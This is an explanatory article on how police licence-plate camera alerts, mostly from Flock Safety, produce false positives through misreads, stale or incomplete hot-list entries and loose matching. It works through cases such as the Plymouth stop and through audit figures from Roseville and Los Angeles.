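# Police camera alerts: false positives, armed stops and the removal of camera networks

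## How a camera alert reaches a police officer

Police in thousands of American communities use cameras that send officers an automatic message when software finds a match with an item on a police list, usually the number plate of a stolen car. Some of these messages, called alerts or hits, are false positives, meaning they point police to a vehicle or person with no connection to the case. Officers acting on false positives have stopped innocent people at gunpoint. Police dogs have bitten some of them, and others have gone to jail. Rankin and Lauer reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) that dozens of cities and agencies have stopped working with the largest supplier of the cameras, amid concern about immigration enforcement and about officers who used the system for private searches.

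Most of these alerts come from automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs), cameras with software that photograph passing vehicles and turn their plates into searchable text. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, traces the technology to the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s, where it was meant to help terrorism investigations. Each capture of a plate by a camera is called a read. The cameras make a read of every car they can, wanted or not, and police never look at most of these reads.

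### From photograph to text

When a car passes a camera on a roadside pole, the camera takes a burst of still pictures. The Falcon, the most common model from the supplier Flock Safety, takes roughly six to 12 per vehicle, according to a ZDNET guide that beSpacific excerpted. Software then has to read the plate number, such as 7ABC123, from these images.

*BLPR* (2026), a technical paper, describes the usual stages of plate recognition. The software first finds the part of the picture that contains a plate. If the plate was photographed from an angle, the software adjusts the image to make it flat and level. It then recognises the characters. Older systems separated the characters and compared each with a stored template. Newer ones use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from a large set of labelled examples to tell a B from an 8. Finally, the software tidies the resulting text.

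Most systems use one neural network to find the plate and a second to read it, according to *A Unified Framework for License Plate Identification and Character-Recognition* (Kumar and Katare, 2026). Kumar and Katare propose merging the two so that the system can run on a small, low-power device. Their training set holds about 37,000 hand-checked pictures of American plates. The pictures vary in lighting, viewpoint, weather, blur, plate design and obstructions, which gives a fair idea of the conditions in which a roadside camera works.

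Machine learning also supplies a description of the car. Flock's cameras record make, model and colour, along with features such as bumper stickers or body damage, according to Axios' *The growing fight over Flock cameras* (2026). According to Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy*, a finished read contains images of the plate and the vehicle, the plate's number and issuing state, the vehicle's characteristics, the date, the time and the camera's location.

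All of this information is an estimate. Flock states in the same policy that its system withholds low-confidence reads from users, but that the plate text may still be incomplete or inaccurate and users should confirm it before acting. The policy doesn't specify the minimum confidence level for showing a read to users.

The system then compares the text of the plate with a hot list, a list of plates police want to find, and sends an alert if there is a match. In its basic form, this step is much simpler than the earlier ones because it is a lookup and needs no machine learning. It can't correct an earlier mistake, so if the software has misread a sedan's plate as that of a stolen truck, the system sends an alert just as it would for the truck.

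Some alerts do not depend on a plate. Flock defines alerts to include matches on vehicle characteristics as well as plates, and it advertises a feature, FreeForm, that lets users set up alerts in ordinary language. In these alerts, machine learning also decides what counts as a match.

### Who writes the hot lists

The most important list in the country is the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database to which police agencies contribute. According to an older paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), one of Flock's most persistent critics, the company checks every plate against NCIC and state police lists and immediately notifies police of a hit. Private owners of Flock cameras can make their own hot lists. A Flock Safety leaflet also lists AMBER alerts, for abducted children, and Silver alerts, usually for missing older people.

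The "hot list" is several lists, which have different authors and are maintained in different ways. In Los Angeles, for example, cameras in police cars check plates against three databases, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026).

The California Department of Justice maintains the first list, and agencies from all over the state enter plates in it. An entry stays until someone finds the vehicle and the agency that made the entry removes it. At the Los Angeles Police Department, a unit of civilian employees does this work around the clock, but it can add and remove only the department's own stolen-vehicle entries. The Los Angeles police keep the second list, where manual entries expire after three days. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department keeps the third, where staff enter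 and remove the plates and no entry expires automatically.

An entry that expires automatically cannot keep triggering alerts on a car for years because a clerk forgot to remove it. However, it lapses after three days even if police still want the car, unless somebody enters it again. The state and sheriff's lists avoid that gap, but they depend on a person to remove each plate once the matter ends.

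### On the officer's screen

About 1,500 Los Angeles police cars have a plate reader built into the dashboard video system, and 140 have one on the roof. Both kinds scan continuously while the car is on. When a plate matches, an alert appears on the car's computer. A car with both kinds can get two alerts for one plate, because the systems come from different companies and each reports its own match.

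The officers can then mark the hit as correct or incorrect, since the software sometimes misreads a letter, a number or the issuing state. They do not have to do anything more. They may be on their way to another call, unable to turn round safely, or out of the car and unable to hear the alert.

According to the inspector general, the alert does not immediately show why the plate is on the list, and officers have to look up the reason on the same computer. Until they do, they may have trouble telling a car stolen last night from one that belongs to a missing person. Department policy requires officers to attempt to verify the record before they make a stop.

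An officer whose own dashboard camera triggers an alert probably has the car in view and, if there is time, can compare the plate on the screen with the plate on the car. A fixed camera may have no officer nearby, so the system sends the alert to officers elsewhere, who then have to find a car that has been moving since the camera photographed it. Los Angeles police can draw on 298 cameras on poles, plus seven on trailers that the department can tow to events such as parades or ball games.

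One town's cameras can produce relatively few alerts. Livermore Police Department's *ALPR Annual Report 2025* lists 78 cameras in the Californian city, mounted on light poles and streetlights, where they read rear plates. In 2025 they produced 225 hits on stolen vehicles and 23 on vehicles linked to felonies, or about five a week.

### Searching the stored reads

Police get an alert when a car they already want passes a camera. The system also stores the plate reads of cars that nobody was looking for, so if a witness to a burglary remembers a plate the next day, a detective can search for it and see where the car has been.

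A detective can search for a car without knowing its whole plate. Flock Safety's product page, *Flock LPR*, describes searches by full, partial or temporary plate, and by what the company calls a Vehicle Signature, which covers make, model, colour and other features. Police can use it to search stored images for a dark pickup with a roof rack and a dented door, for example. The search returns a set of candidates for an investigator to judge. If officers then stop one of those cars, they do so because the investigator chose it, not because it matched a hot list.

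How far back police can search depends partly on how long the agency keeps its reads. Los Angeles keeps them for five years, although ordinary users of the Motorola and Axon data can search only the latest two years. Livermore deletes its reads within a year unless they become evidence. Flock's default was 30 days until August 2026, when the company announced a cut to seven days, with exceptions for evidence in a specific case and for agencies that choose a longer period. Flock said then that roughly 90 per cent of searches already took place within a week of the read (quoted in ACLU, 2026).

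Deleting plate reads sooner limits searches of past reads but has almost no effect on alerts, which require only a new read and a list to compare it with. If a city deleted every unmatched read within an hour, its officers would still receive the same alerts, both correct and false.

### How an entry in one state can stop a car in another

Agencies share reads, and they share hot lists. The two arrangements work separately, and most of the public argument has been about the first.

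According to a Flock Safety blog statement on sharing, each customer owns the reads from its own cameras, and an administrator there decides which other agencies may search them. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can take part. Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, found that police in the small town of Cheshire searched their own reads about 1,680 times between early April and early May 2026, while outside agencies searched them just under 19,000 times. In Monroe the figures were 58 and 11,493.

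Some places limit sharing much more strictly. Los Angeles shares its reads with 15 other Californian agencies under written agreements, and state law forbids Californian police to share them with federal agencies. A Connecticut law that takes effect on October 1, 2026 bars sharing with police outside the state, except those of New York, Rhode Island and Massachusetts, members of joint task forces, and agencies with a warrant. Flock has promised customers a filter by type of offence, which would let a city allow outside agencies to search its reads for a murder suspect but refuse searches about immigration.

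Hot lists are shared separately from camera reads. Suppose police in Ohio take a report of a stolen car and enter its plate in NCIC. A month later, the car passes a camera in Georgia whose software checks plates against NCIC. The software finds the entry and alerts the local police, who stop the car. Nobody in Georgia has searched Ohio's reads, and the two departments need no sharing agreement or prior contact.

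That helps when the car is stolen, since thieves cross state lines. But the officer making the stop relies on a record that a stranger wrote. If the owner got the car back in the second week and the entry is still there, the Georgia officer has no direct knowledge of it and must check with Ohio. Restrictions on sharing reads do not block alerts based on another state's entry. The Connecticut law strictly limits outside searches but expressly allows police to compare plates with state and federal hot lists.

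### Suppliers and scale

Three companies supply the Los Angeles police, and the same three come up most often elsewhere. Flock Safety, founded in 2017 and based in Atlanta, sells mainly pole cameras, to police but also to businesses and neighbourhood associations. Motorola Solutions became a Los Angeles supplier by buying Vigilant Solutions, an older plate-reader firm, in 2019. Axon, which also makes Tasers and body cameras, added plate reading to the dashboard video system that the department already had. Axon's evidence software cannot search for plates, so officers search Axon's reads through Flock's application. The inspector general found no written agreement on how Flock must secure those reads.

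Flock, the largest of the three in plate reading, says it has more than 120,000 cameras and a network ten times the size of its nearest competitor's. *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns for the cameras' removal, supports the camera count. It counted 123,638 in service in device records that a security researcher had downloaded from Flock's servers. Volunteers have separately mapped 142,848 active plate readers of all makes, 115,062 of them Flock's. That would give Flock about four-fifths of the total, but a map of street locations is poorly suited to counting cameras in police cars, where most of the Los Angeles ones are.

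Flock says that its network scans vehicles more than 20 billion times a month, according to a company profile on The Washington Times website. That is roughly 5,500 reads per camera per day across 120,000 cameras. *Here's The Unimaginably Huge Number Of Pictures Taken By Flock Cameras* (Tsui, 2026) gives 20 billion as the number of pictures, which is a different measure because one passing car yields several pictures. In Los Angeles alone, cameras from all three suppliers made 210,568,103 reads in August and September 2025, or about 3.5 million a day.

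Fortune (2026) reported in August that Flock had passed $500 million in annual recurring revenue, and that more than half of its new revenue came from products other than plate readers, including video cameras, drones and gunshot detectors. In early December, Flock announced that it would lay off 28 per cent of its staff after what its founders called its most challenging year (Gibbs, 2026, *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash*).

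Police also receive alerts from cameras other than plate readers. Some use software to detect what appears to be a gun in the video, and others to compare passing faces with photographs of people police are looking for.

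## The different ways an alert can be wrong

An alert is right only if the software read the plate correctly and the hot-list entry identifies a vehicle that police still want. The software produces the alert by comparing the plate reading with the hot list, and this comparison doesn't check either condition.

The software can misread an innocent car's plate as one on the list, or it can read the plate correctly and match it to an entry that should not be there. An officer who compares the plate on the screen with the plate on the car has a good chance of catching a misread, but won't catch a bad entry this way because the two plates match.

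### Misreads

A misread happens when the software gets the issuing state, the plate type or, often, a single character wrong. In Morristown, Tennessee, in June 2024, a Flock camera read the letter O as a zero, and officers detained a couple at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car. The case appears in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), an article that lists known incidents. The Institute is a public-interest law firm that represents residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over the cities' plate readers.

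Software also tends to confuse 2 and 7, in both directions. A Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2 in April 2024. A camera in Española, New Mexico, read a final 2 as a 7 in 2023, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. Police there handcuffed a 12-year-old girl whose older sister was driving.

Some misreads have physical causes. Police in Atherton, California, stopped a driver in 2021 after a plate reader misread a partly dirty plate, and a sheriff's office in South Carolina blamed a tinted plate cover for a misread in 2024. Glare and badly aligned cameras can also cause misreads.

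A misread plate triggers an alert only if the incorrect text matches a plate number on the hot list. Most misreads match nothing, so neither the police nor the driver hears of them.

The software can also read every character correctly and still misidentify the plate. The same number can appear on plates from two states, or on two types of plate from one state, such as temporary and permanent. A plate can therefore be identified only by its number, state and type together. In October 2023, a Flock camera in Sedgwick County, Kansas, failed to distinguish between temporary and permanent plates, and sheriff's deputies detained an innocent couple at gunpoint.

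The best-known mistake about which state issued a plate happened in Aurora, Colorado, in 2020. Police stopped a mother and her family at gunpoint because their Colorado plate had matched the record of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The city settled the case for $1.9 million in 2024. CBS News attributes the mistake to police, who took the plate for one from another state, while the Institute for Justice lists it as a misread by the camera. In 2021, the research firm IPVM found that early Flock systems got the state wrong in about one in ten reads, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*.

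An officer can easily miss this kind of error because the number on the screen matches the number on the car. The officer also has to check the state and the plate type to see the problem.

### Bad entries on the list

A stale record is an entry that was correct when it was made but stayed on the hot list after the matter ended. In November 2018, Brian Hofer and his younger brother were driving a rental car to their parents' home for Thanksgiving. Police had recovered the car after an earlier theft but had not updated the hot list. In Hercules, California, a plate reader made by Vigilant matched the car with the old entry, and officers held both brothers at gunpoint.

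The camera read the plate correctly, and the plate was on the list. Hofer, who now runs the privacy group Secure Justice, told CBS News that officers need to check matches by hand, but that this is not enough because the list entry itself can be wrong.

Rental cars are an obvious case because the next customer knows nothing of the car's history. Police in Greenville, South Carolina, detained two women in 2022 over another recovered rental that was still on a hot list. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told The Drive, a motoring site, that the company has a feature called "suppression" for entries that are already resolved, and he also gave a rental car as an example.

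Other entries are wrong from the start because someone listed the wrong plate. According to the Institute for Justice, officers in Colorado mistakenly added three innocent drivers' plates to Flock hot lists, and police then pulled each driver over repeatedly. These cases occurred in Jefferson County in August 2025, Boulder County in December 2025 and Cherry Hills in April 2026.

A misread depends on one set of photographs, and the next camera may well read the same plate correctly. A wrong entry typically causes repeated alerts, because it produces a match whenever the car passes a camera that uses the list. Better cameras only make that match more reliable. Even if an officer apologises and lets the driver go, the alerts will continue until somebody corrects the entry.

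Some bad entries come from attempts to compensate for bad reads. The Institute for Justice found cases in which officers had entered several versions of one plate, partly to allow for errors in character recognition. Suppose police want a car whose plate contains an O, and an officer adds a second version with a zero in case the camera confuses the two. If another car has the plate with the zero, the camera can read it correctly and still trigger an alert that leads police to stop an innocent driver. Anyone tallying the causes of false alerts would probably count this as human error, though the officer was trying to work around the camera's misreads.

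### From a lost plate in Los Angeles to four police cars in Minnesota

A stop in Plymouth, Minnesota, on June 28, 2026 is harder to classify. The driver, Joel Feder, is in charge of content at The Drive and was testing a $155,000 Range Rover on loan from Jaguar Land Rover. He describes the stop in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* (2026), and the officer who led it gives his account in the Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026).

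The Range Rover had a New Jersey manufacturer's plate, the kind Jaguar Land Rover puts on cars it lends to the press. These plates have four digits and three letters, and the second pair of digits is much smaller than the other characters. Feder's was 34 10 DTM, with a small 10.

The trouble began when the plate from another car in the fleet, 34 03 DTM, went missing during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The company told police it was lost, but the plate was recorded as 34 DTM, without the small digits. It is unclear from the officer's account whether the company gave an incomplete number or somebody in law enforcement typed one.

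The officer believed the Los Angeles Police Department had taken the report. Feder later traced it to the county sheriff's station for the Malibu area, as he described on The Drive's podcast *I Reported on Flock's Cameras. Now I'm One of the System's Mistakes*. He explained that police file a lost plate as stolen because whoever finds it could put it on another car. The entry then went into the FBI's national database, NCIC, which accepted it with two digits missing.

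Plymouth has 18 Flock cameras. About two days before the stop, one of them photographed the Range Rover and police received an alert. An officer looked for the car but couldn't find it, because Feder kept it in his garage.

At about 11:52 on the Sunday morning, another alert came in for a stolen New Jersey plate, 34DTM. The officer who received it searched NCIC for 34DTM and found the record of a lost manufacturer's plate. His search could only confirm that the entry behind the alert existed, because he had typed in the text of that entry. To find out whether police wanted the car in the photograph, he would have had to search for the number in the photograph, 3410DTM.

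The officer then found the Range Rover parked and empty outside a Kohl's department store. It had no front plate, but it had a rear one, and the police also had Flock's close-up of that plate. When an officer later showed Feder the image on his phone, the plate clearly read 34 10 DTM, but nobody had noticed the 10.

Officers waited for the driver to come back while a drone flew overhead. Feder and his wife got in, and he had reversed about two feet when four police cars boxed them in. The officers ordered the couple out and questioned them separately. They checked the vehicle identification number and found no problem, which suggested that the Range Rover itself was not stolen, but they still believed that its plates were.

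Feder reached Jaguar Land Rover by phone, and the company's press fleet manager explained the plate format to the officer. Police closed the call at 13:13, 80 minutes after it began. The officer noted in his report summary that the plate number in the alert was incomplete.

The plate stayed flagged after police cleared Feder. Plymouth police could not change an entry that another agency had made, so the officer told the company to have it corrected in Los Angeles. He also advised Feder not to drive the Range Rover again before the fleet's staff collected it the next day, since cameras in a neighbouring town could set off the same alert. According to Feder, the officer said that police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week.

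### Why an incomplete plate produced a match

Feder at first assumed that Flock's software had missed the small digits. Josh Thomas, the company's chief communications officer, gave him a different explanation, reproduced in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026). Thomas said that Flock's system had 34 DTM on its list and found those characters on the Range Rover. It had no instruction to reject a plate with extra characters, so the result would have been the same if the 10 had been full size.

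Thomas said Flock set up the system this way because police want it. Police sometimes have only a partial plate. A witness to a hit-and-run might remember just the first two characters and the last three, and a system that required a complete match would be useless to the detective. Flock therefore sends the alert and, according to Thomas, tries to train officers to compare the plate they are looking for with the one in the picture.

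He said police want an alert if "any of the characters" they have entered get read. He presumably meant all the entered characters, in the right order, with others allowed in between, since a literal reading would produce an alert for every plate with a 3 in it. Even under that rule, the entry 34 DTM, which is missing two middle digits, would match 100 plates, from 34 00 DTM to 34 99 DTM, only one of which was lost.

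It is not quite clear what text the software produced. If it read 34 DTM and dropped the 10, it misread the plate and the result happened to match an incomplete entry exactly. If it read 34 10 DTM and ignored the 10 when it compared the plate with the list, it read the plate accurately but matched it loosely. Thomas' remark about a full-size 10 supports the second version, but he also said the system had returned the characters 34 DTM.

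Partial matching makes sense when police know they have only part of a plate. A detective with five characters from a witness expects several candidates and will check each one. In Plymouth, nobody knew the entry was partial. It looked like a complete plate, and the alert did not show officers that the car's plate had two more digits. Feder suggested to Thomas that Flock mark such matches, for example by circling the extra characters. Thomas called this "fair feedback" and said the company had already talked to the FBI about giving officers more context.

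Langley, the chief executive, mostly blamed NCIC. He told The Drive that the database is "a static comma-separated file", in effect a plain list, with no way to send corrections back. That helps explain why the entry was so hard to remove. But Flock chose how to compare plates with the list and what to show officers when it found a match, so it could have labelled this match as partial whatever the format of the FBI's file.

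### The same entry in Nebraska

A second motoring journalist, Tim Esterdahl, was driving home in a Range Rover Sport in western Nebraska when an officer stopped him. The car had another of Jaguar Land Rover's fleet plates, which began and ended with the same characters as the one lost in California, and it had matched the same incomplete entry.

Esterdahl described the stop in Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026). The officer soon concluded that the car probably wasn't stolen, but he could not find its VIN in the police database. Carmakers lend out press cars without first selling or titling them, so the cars often do not appear in the records officers use. Esterdahl showed him insurance papers, proof of ownership and permission to drive the car. The officer kept checking, and the stop lasted about 90 minutes in 98-degree heat.

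The VIN had given officers some reassurance in Plymouth, but here it made an innocent driver look more suspicious. A VIN also identifies only the vehicle, so even a clean result can't show that the plates belong on the car.

By then, Jaguar Land Rover had told journalists that only one plate was missing. It had also sent a replacement for the plate on Esterdahl's car. The replacement reached the regional fleet office the day before the stop, but nobody had fitted it yet.

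The Nebraska stop almost certainly took place in July, although the Institute for Justice puts it in June. Esterdahl wrote about it on July 15 as something that had happened that day, and he mentioned the news coverage of Feder's case, which began on July 8. A July date would mean the bad entry was still producing alerts more than two weeks after police in Plymouth had established that it was wrong and told the company how to have it corrected. In mid-July Feder said he understood that the Los Angeles report had been corrected, but he had no proof.

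### Camera, list or officer

The people involved mostly agree that the incomplete entry started the trouble, but they disagree about who else was at fault. Esterdahl thought that the camera system had worked as Flock programmed it to and that his officer had behaved well. Thomas defended the system and said that officers should compare the plates. Plymouth's city council asked for a report on the stop. The city's police chief, Eric Fadden, told Feder that his officers had missed the 10 and that Flock had done its job.

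The defence of the camera may well be correct, but it covers only whether the camera read the plate correctly. Even then, an alert is false if the car has no connection to the matter police are investigating. In Hofer's stop, the camera read his plate correctly and the match was exact, but the alert was false because the car was no longer stolen. A supplier's accuracy rate for reading plates, however high, doesn't measure the quality of a police department's hot lists.

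In Plymouth, Flock supplied both the camera and the software that treated 34 10 DTM as a match for 34 DTM. Flock therefore had some responsibility for the alert even if the camera read every character on the Range Rover's plate correctly.

Any one of several changes would probably have prevented the stop. If the database had held the full number, the system should not have matched it to Feder's plate. NCIC could have rejected an incomplete number, or at least required whoever entered it to mark it as partial. Flock could have flagged the extra digits. The officers could have looked more carefully at the photograph, or at the car, which was in front of them while Feder was still in the shop.

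These remedies differ in how many people they would protect. An officer who notices the 10 spares only that driver. Correcting the entry removes the problem for every car in the Jaguar Land Rover fleet. Labeling partial matches would also help with other incomplete entries, including undiscovered ones. Blaming the officers is fair, since they had the evidence and missed it, but that diagnosis is the least useful for preventing another stop.

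In Flock's favour, plate readers did not create this kind of mistake. Fadden said that American states issue more than 8,000 plate formats, and that an officer behind Feder at a traffic light could easily have missed the small 10, typed in 34 DTM and stopped him just the same. But the officer would have had to be behind that particular car and have some reason to look up its plate. The cameras check every car that passes, which is how an incomplete entry from California came to affect several drivers in Minnesota and another in Nebraska within a few weeks.

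### How the known cases divide

The Institute for Justice reviewed media reports and court records and found at least 27 mistaken stops, detentions and arrests since 2018, most of them since 2023. Machine errors caused about a third. The rest involved human error, where officers had entered the wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them.

The Institute included only cases involving fixed plate readers. It left out traffic cameras, toll cameras and readers on police vehicles, so a mistaken stop that began with a dashboard reader in a Los Angeles police car would not count. It built on earlier tallies by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and by CBS News, which had verified more than a dozen wrongful stops in a six-month investigation. A separate list, the Institute for Justice's *Database of ALPR abuse* (2026), covers deliberate misuse, such as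 an officer's private searches, and had reached 279 incidents by December.

The figure of 27 does not match the list of incidents below it, which has 37, partly because the list kept growing. The Institute dates its last update of the article to July 20, 2026, and four of the incidents are from August and September and two more are from July. Without those six, 31 remain. One of them is a set of 1,427 alerts to police in Roseville, California, over two years, rather than a stop. The Institute does not identify the 27 cases behind its estimate of one-third, so nobody else can check that estimate exactly.

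The short descriptions in the list allow a rough comparison. Leaving out Roseville, nine of the 36 incidents are fairly clear misreads, including Aurora and the temporary plate in Kansas. Another nine involve stale or mistaken entries, including Hofer's stop and the three in Colorado. The Institute also describes the Plymouth and Nebraska stops as misreads, although Flock and the Plymouth police chief both attribute the problem to the entry. Misreads make up 31 per cent of the incidents if those two stops are included, and 25 per cent otherwise.

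In most of the other 16 cases, police connected the wrong car or person with a crime after looking at stored images, sometimes because the car resembled the one they wanted.

Machine and human error are hard to separate, and CBS News found that the mistakes it examined often involved both. Accounts of a single stop can also differ. In 2023, officers in Española held a 17-year-old at gunpoint. The Institute for Justice attributed the stop to incorrect information that officers had entered into the system, while CBS News reported only that they had mistaken his car for one linked to a series of armed robberies.

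A bigger problem with using the one-third figure to judge the cameras is that it describes cases that reached a journalist or a court, almost all of them because police had acted on the mistake. When an officer notices a misread on the screen and doesn't make the stop, the driver never finds out. In Roseville, where the Institute's figure covers alerts instead of stops, the cameras had misread the plate 71 per cent of the time. Officers can catch many of those errors by looking at the plate, but they can't catch a stale or mistaken entry that way. Bad entries therefore probably cause a larger share of the stops than of the false alerts.

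## How often alerts are wrong

Measuring how often alerts are wrong requires a count of all alerts, not just a list of wrongful stops. The Institute for Justice found no national database of errors, and only one place, the village of Oak Park, Illinois, that published regular reports on them. A few other police departments and oversight bodies have released figures. Depending on the figure used, 3, 32, 47 or 71 per cent of alerts are wrong.

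Those percentages differ so much partly because they have different denominators. The misread rate is the share of all plate reads that the software gets wrong. The false-alert rate is the share of alerts that point police to a vehicle with no connection to the case, whether because of a misread or a bad entry on the hot list. The wrongful-stop rate is the share of drivers stopped because of an alert who are innocent.

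In Roseville, California, the software had read the plate correctly in 29 per cent of alerts. The headline of Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* gave that figure as the cameras' overall success rate, but the cameras also read a great many plates that triggered no alert, and the Roseville figures don't cover those.

### Why an accurate camera can send many false alerts

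Police have reason to look for only a minority of the cars that pass a camera. When this share, called the base rate, is very low, even rare errors can account for many of the alerts. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a town's cameras scan a million cars, of which 100, or one in 10,000, are wanted. The software catches 93 per cent of the wanted cars, so police get 93 true alerts. It misses the other seven, perhaps because glare or dirt made their plates unreadable.

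If one in 100 of about a million reads is wrong, there are about 10,000 misreads. Nearly all of them match nothing on the hot list, but if one in 1,000 happens to match a listed plate, police get 10 false alerts. Together with 93 correct alerts, that makes 103, of which about 10 per cent are false.

If one misread in 200 matches a listed plate, 50 of the 143 alerts are false, or about 35 per cent. The cameras still get 99 reads in 100 right.

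A misread plate is more likely to match a hot list entry when the list is longer or when matching is loose, as in the Plymouth stop. Confusing an 8 with a 9 usually produces another valid plate number, which may well belong to a stolen car.

The share of cars that are wanted matters just as much. If only one car in 100,000 were wanted, the cameras would send about nine true alerts per million reads. With the same 10 false alerts, more than half of all alerts would be false. The share of alerts that are false could therefore be much higher in a suburb with few stolen cars than in a city with many, even with identical cameras and the same hot list.

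All the false alerts so far come from misreads. Suppose that another 20 of the million cars have stale records from earlier thefts. The software also reads 93 per cent of those plates and sends about 19 more false alerts.

| Illustrative case, per million reads | True alerts | False alerts from misreads | False alerts from stale records | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 misread in 1,000 matches the list | 93 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
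| 1 misread in 200 matches the list | 93 | 50 | 0 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000, plus stale records | 93 | 10 | 19 | 24% |
| 1 in 200, plus stale records | 93 | 50 | 19 | 43% |
| Perfect cameras, plus stale records | 100 | 0 | 20 | 17% |

Even cameras that made no errors would flag every car with an outdated record along with every wanted car, so about one alert in six would still be false.

The wrongful-stop rate depends on what officers do after an alert. In the case where 43 per cent of alerts are false, suppose officers follow up every alert and check the plates by eye. This catches nine in 10 misreads but none of the stale records. They then stop 93 wanted cars and 24 innocent drivers, 19 of them because of stale records, so about 21 per cent of the stops are wrongful. The town could truthfully report an error rate of 1 per cent, 21 per cent or 43 per cent for the same cameras over the same period.

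### Roseville's misread plates

Roseville has the most direct published count of misreads among alerts. Its police department reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024, and reported that 1,011 of them, or 71 per cent, were misreads and 416 were correct matches. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because staff compared the plates before officers acted.

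In Roseville, 71 per cent of alerts were false. That can happen even when cameras read most plates correctly, if few of the plates they read are on the hot list. In the worked example, with 93 true alerts per million reads, about 226 false alerts would give the same rate. Cameras that misread 7 per cent of plates would produce that many if about one misread in 310 matched the hot list.

Roseville's error rate may also be slightly too low, because the department counted an alert as correct if the plate matched, even if police no longer wanted the car. Its dispatchers must ask the agency that made the entry whether it is still current, but the published figures don't separate out any outdated entries they found.

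Some of the 1,011 misreads involved the same car, and repeated misreads of one regular commuter's plate can raise a town's false-alert rate considerably. Carscoops (2026), drawing on police records that Business Insider obtained, described a driver whose plate matched a stolen vehicle's because the software kept reading a 9 as an 8. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an article by the public relations firm Red Banyan, reports that this happened at least six times and that a dispatch supervisor wrote that staff had memorised the plate.

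The 71 per cent can't include missed vehicles, although Carscoops also listed them among its causes, because a camera that misses a car sends no alert about it. Jalopnik reported that Roseville's cameras did fail to alert police to vehicles linked to real crimes, but those failures should be counted separately.

Flock told Business Insider that Roseville's set-up was unusual. It said the city had older hardware, with cameras higher and farther from the road than the company recommends, and wanted pictures only of the backs of vehicles. The older hardware and the camera placement could well explain a high misread rate. The rear-only pictures are a less persuasive explanation, because Livermore's cameras also read rear plates. Jalopnik objected that Flock installs and maintains its own cameras and could have replaced or moved the bad ones.

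In April 2025, after the period police reviewed, a supervisor in Roseville told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong, according to Red Banyan. The 71 per cent figure does not necessarily apply to the whole country, because other cities have different cameras, hot lists and base rates. But Roseville was a paying customer using the product on real streets, and for at least two years most of the alerts it reviewed were wrong.

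### What the Los Angeles audit counted

The Los Angeles figures concern a different error. In July 2026, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General reported that cameras in police cars sent officers 50,183 alerts in August and September 2025 (50,180 in another passage of its review). These alerts involved 5,911 different plates, an average of more than eight alerts per plate, partly because several police cars at the same scene can each scan the same plate.

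Officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but further investigation found that the cars were not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles. Police also recovered 24 stolen plates from cars that nobody had reported stolen. Sixty-eight stops led to 74 arrests, and officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of those stops. There were nine pursuits.

Police recorded 337 recoveries and 161 cars that were not stolen. The most widely quoted statistic, 32 per cent, is the 161 as a share of the combined 498. It is a fair description of the cars that officers investigated and could classify as stolen or not.

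But the 32 per cent figure leaves out almost all the alerts. The recorded outcome for 4,575 of the alerts was "no action taken". Officers may have chosen that option or simply left it in place, since the software fills it in by default. Surely only some of those cars were stolen, but nobody established which.

The 32 per cent figure also does not measure how often the cameras misread plates, because the software had read the plate correctly in all 161 alerts. Officers can mark a hit as incorrect, but the inspector general did not report how many hits they had marked.

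Dividing the 161 by all 5,911 plates gives a much lower figure, 2.7 per cent, but this treats the entry for every plate that nobody followed up as correct. It is therefore a rough minimum for the share of entries that were wrong. The real share could be a good deal higher, and the audit doesn't show how much.

404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quoted the department as saying that these cases generally came from late updates to records. Another police force or the car's owner might be slow to clear a plate after the car was found. That fits the inspector general's description of the problem.

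### The limits of the Los Angeles data

The outcome data covers only Axon's cameras inside police cars. The Motorola cameras on the roofs of some cars cannot record what officers did about an alert, and the data also excludes the Motorola and Flock cameras on poles. Dividing 50,183 by the department's 210.6 million reads would give a meaningless rate, because many of the reads came from cameras whose alerts were not counted.

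Even the Axon records can be incomplete or wrong. The software lets officers choose only one outcome, though a stop might end with both an arrest and a recovered car. Officers in several cars can record different outcomes for the same incident. The inspector general found 1,182 alerts where the chosen outcome did not match what had happened.

The categories also overlap or count different things. Subtracting the 4,575 alerts with no action and the 1,182 with inaccurate outcomes from the 5,911 plates leaves only 154, which is fewer than either the 161 cars that were not stolen or the 337 recoveries. It is also unclear whether the recoveries include the stops that ended in arrests. If all 68 of those stops were additional correct alerts, the 32 per cent would fall to 28 per cent.

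The inspector general warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did, and recommended a standard way to document stops that begin with an alert. Several news outlets were less careful. 404 Media stated that police had pulled over 161 innocent people. Straight Arrow News, in *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen*, also reported that all 161 findings followed traffic stops, and that Flock's cameras had an error rate of 32.3 per cent.

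There is no count of how many of the 161 cars police stopped, so Los Angeles has no known wrongful-stop rate. The inspector general refers to "subsequent investigations" in the review and did not find that police stopped every car. The outcomes officers can select include "not stolen", which an officer could presumably choose after looking up the record or finding the car parked and empty. Some of the cases probably did involve stops, quite possibly frightening ones.

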